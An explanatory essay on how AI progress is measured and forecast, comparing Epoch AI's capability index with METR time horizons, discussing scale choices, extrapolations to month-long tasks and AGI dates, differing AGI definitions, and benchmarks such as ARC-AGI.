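Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an even chance on a two-hour task, and its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes.

The two graphs mostly show the same progress in different units. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, compared their capability scores (*C*, before Epoch AI rescaled them) with METR's results, and found that

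horizon in minutes ≈ *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The fit explains 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Equal steps in capability therefore correspond to equal multiples of time.

| Capability | Step | Predicted horizon | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (about GPT-4) | | 4 minutes | |
| 2.1 | 0.5 | 24 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2.6 (about GPT-5) | 0.5 | 2.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 3.1 | 0.5 | 16 hours | 13.4 hours |

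Progress looks steady when plotted from the first column and explosive when plotted from the third. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not scale linearly with ECI points. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would mean a horizon about ten times as long.

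### Order without trustworthy gaps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that both graphs put models in roughly the right order but that neither reliably shows the size of the gaps between them. The ECI converts benchmark scores into capability using an S-shaped curve, which determines the size of every gap. On this curve, a model gains one unit by improving from 27 to 50 per cent and two units by improving from 50 to 88 per cent.

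Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the four models score 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent on the same benchmark. Converting these scores with a straight line gives a different pattern of progress from converting them with an S-curve that is equally steep at 50 per cent. The last column shows the odds of a correct answer, which are the exponential of the S-curve's result.

| Year | Score | Ability, straight line | Ability, S-curve | Odds of a correct answer |
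|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 19 |

Progress slows in the third column, stays almost steady in the fourth and speeds up in the fifth, although the order of the models never changes.

A single benchmark exaggerates the problem, because the real index combines many benchmarks, and a model near the top of one may be in the middle of a harder one. Ho and colleagues fitted both a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and an S-curve to their full data. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 86.8 and 86.4 per cent. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would hardly alter the broad shape of the graph. The index also correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. But ranks are a poor measure of speed, since a company that splits one large upgrade into ten small releases raises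 the top rank by ten instead of one.

Lewis is more worried that the tests have changed along with the models. From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were building models that were good at these things. He estimates that the new benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The ECI method is meant to allow for this, but its adjustment depends on the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape.

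Both measures seem to show that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, while METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to four. People often treat this agreement as confirmation, but Lewis points out that METR's task set also combines two kinds of task, very short software actions and longer projects, and that scores start rising faster at about the point where the short tasks run out.

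Longer tasks can separate models more sharply because they have more steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time, while a model at 95 per cent finishes it 36 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like acceleration on longer tasks.

Lewis admits that a real acceleration would fit the same data. But the evidence for one is weaker than the agreement between the graphs suggests. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

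The same doubt applies to a more recent claim by METR, which spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark index Anthropic uses, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Changing the index's zero or unit wouldn't affect this ratio, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others would. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

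The choice of models also affects the estimate, which was about 1.7 before METR included unreleased ones. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

### What an hour of human work measures

Equal numbers of hours need not be equal amounts of capability, even though time horizons look like a better scale because hours have a true zero and equal units. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis says this example is perhaps a "cheap shot", because the estimates are so uncertain, but any steady doubling has the same consequence.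 If horizons double every six months, the last seven months always account for more progress than all of earlier history.

His explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. An adult who knows the times tables answers a question from them much faster than a child who has to work it out, but the same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in maths could answer far faster. On this view, the horizon grows exponentially because people slow down so much on hard tasks, and capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the horizon. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code, so a "ten-hour task" would take someone who knows the system about one hour.

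If every task took insiders a tenth of the time, all horizons would shrink tenfold and the doubling time would stay the same. But equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

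METR's curve can also give odd results. Lewis reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25 per cent. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve drops more steeply and passes 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

METR doesn't claim much precision for its time horizons. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in mid-2026, and that a horizon is not the length of time a system can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed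 at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some commenters replying to Lewis defend the graphs. One says that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, so steady growth in one is exponential growth in the other. The formula from Ho and colleagues supports this, but it doesn't show which unit, if either, matches what people mean by capability. Another commenter doubts that even temperature has one natural scale, since a single degree matters far more near absolute zero than on a warm day. This commenter argues that engineers deal with the problem by choosing an outcome they need and testing which measurements predict it.

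Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option, because the price of an upgrade at least reflects what it is worth to someone. But even a trend in a meaningful unit can be unsafe to extrapolate. A third commenter, who agrees that revenue is a good measure, points out that if its trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### From a trend to a date

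The choice of scale can change which extrapolation looks natural, but not when a model reaches a given threshold. Suppose the best horizon was 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours in four successive years. It will reach 64 hours in three more years if it keeps doubling, or in fourteen if it keeps growing by 4 hours a year, as it did in the last year.

Past data can help us choose between these. METR fitted several curves to data on models from 2019 to early 2025, and an exponential matched the data much better than a straight line. This is a good partial answer to Lewis. A forecaster who wants to know when models will be able to finish month-long software tasks needs a regular trend, but doesn't need hours to be equal units of capability.

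The date still depends on which part of the trend the forecaster extrapolates. One month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above the horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Source of the trend | Date for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, METR's task set of January 2026 | January 2027 |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, METR's earlier task set | March 2027 |
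| 7 months | METR's original long-run trend | Spring 2028 |

The first two rows differ only because METR (2026) changed its tasks. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. METR's original paper, which started from much weaker models, forecast the one-month horizon for 2030.

Forecasting a date for AGI requires further assumptions. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, says the recent growth of about tenfold a year suggests that AGI is about three years away, although it also says growth will probably slow.

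Some forecasters instead expect the doublings to speed up. An AGI could presumably finish tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. To reach an infinite horizon in a finite time, each doubling must eventually take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes 5 per cent less, they need 80 months. There is little data for estimating this percentage. According to METR, varying the corresponding number in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

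The forecast also depends on the choice of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, with similar rates of growth. At four months per doubling, the shorter horizons would take about two years to reach the current level for software work.

AI's performance on real work may lag further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's graph greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. He finds that the horizon at 80 per cent success for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. These data are closer to what an employer wants to know, but they cover only a few months. Staff may also give harder work to a better model, which would hide some of its progress.

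### Separate dates for separate abilities

A single scale gives one date for when AI passes human experts. In the Policy Lab's first attempt to put people on the ECI scale, GPT-5 had already passed the domain experts in 2025. The later version uses four abilities and gives separate forecasts for three of them. The table compares its main solution, which six of ten runs reached, with the solution the other four runs reached.

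| | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Already above every human tier, with a probability of 85 to 95 per cent | About the same |
| Agentic work | Level with skilled generalists in August 2026, above committees of experts by mid-2027 | Above every human tier soon |
| Abstract puzzles | Above domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 | Still below the average person in August 2026 |

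These dates assume that the best models keep improving at the rate they did over a recent 18-month period. In the main solution, the 95 per cent intervals extend years past the central dates, but all end by 2035. In the other solution, the intervals are very wide for everything except puzzles. Because the dates are so uncertain, how far apart they are matters more than the exact months.

Even the central date for puzzles may already be obsolete. The lab made its forecast in late August, and in September OpenAI reported a score of 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, one of the main benchmarks for that ability.

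People who agree about all these trends could therefore say that AI has already passed experts, will pass them next year or will pass them in 2028, depending only on which ability or which experts they have in mind.

### Broad and narrow definitions of AGI

Different definitions of AGI lead to different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster considers ten kinds of work, and thinks AI is equally likely to overtake people at each of them at any time in the next 20 years, independently of the others. Her median forecast is 1.3 years for AI to overtake people at at least one kind of work, 10 years for any particular kind, and 18.7 years for all ten. If she expected AI to overtake people at all ten at the same time, the three medians would be the same. The less closely AI's abilities rise together, the more the definition of AGI affects the forecast.

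Two questions on Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, show the effect. The narrower one is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a conversation test, a language-reasoning test and a school maths exam, and learn an old video game. The broader one adds tests of expert knowledge and programming, a harder conversation test, and assembling a model car with a robot. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the narrower question and October 2032 for the broader one. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so the extra demands probably account for most of the four-year gap.

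In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. The median forecast for its arrival, if it arrives by then, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

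This is about 18 years later than the broader Metaculus date, but the difference in definitions can't easily explain the whole gap. The institute's definition covers far more occupations but doesn't require a robot, so neither definition is harder in every respect. The two groups of forecasters also differ. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

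AI Impacts' late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers is the best evidence that much of the disagreement has nothing to do with breadth. Respondents who estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined forecast that reached 50 per cent in 2047. Among those who estimated when machines could do every occupation by the same standard, the forecast reached 50 per cent in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

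The answers are old, and researchers might give earlier dates now. But a change of wording that should have made almost no difference moved the forecast far more than the extra tests on Metaculus did. Measuring how much of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions would require asking the same forecasters about several definitions, with the questions otherwise worded the same way. Until then, it seems reasonable to attribute a few years of the difference to the breadth of the definition, and much of the rest to different expectations and to the way people answer unfamiliar questions.

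### Weak spots that closed and weak spots that remain

Under a broad definition, the arrival of AGI depends on the ability AI is slowest to acquire, so a sceptic can point to something AI does badly and conclude that AGI is far away. This argument is weaker because such shortcomings can disappear quickly. The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 3 per cent in May 2025, and 16 months later OpenAI reported 95 per cent.

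ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and it scored 99.9 per cent the same day with software that OpenAI had designed to manage its working notes.

A low score is therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit, but a later high score doesn't show that the weakness has gone. Developers knew about both tests and had good reason to work on them, and ARC-AGI-2's designers still built another test that people found easy and models failed almost completely. A high score on the next such test when it first appears would be better evidence of a general improvement.

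How long a weakness lasts may depend on whether a computer can check the answers. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when success is quick and easy to verify. The ARC puzzles and games meet that condition, and so do most maths and coding problems. Choosing a promising line of research does not meet it, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

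METR's results from 20 November 2026 fit this pattern. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say these abilities are also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

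The system is supposed to automate research, so its failure to produce a single useful design is a clear weakness and more relevant than a low score on a puzzle. But this is one result from one organisation, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores looked just as bad in March. A second round of results on the same tasks would show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or only started from a lower level.
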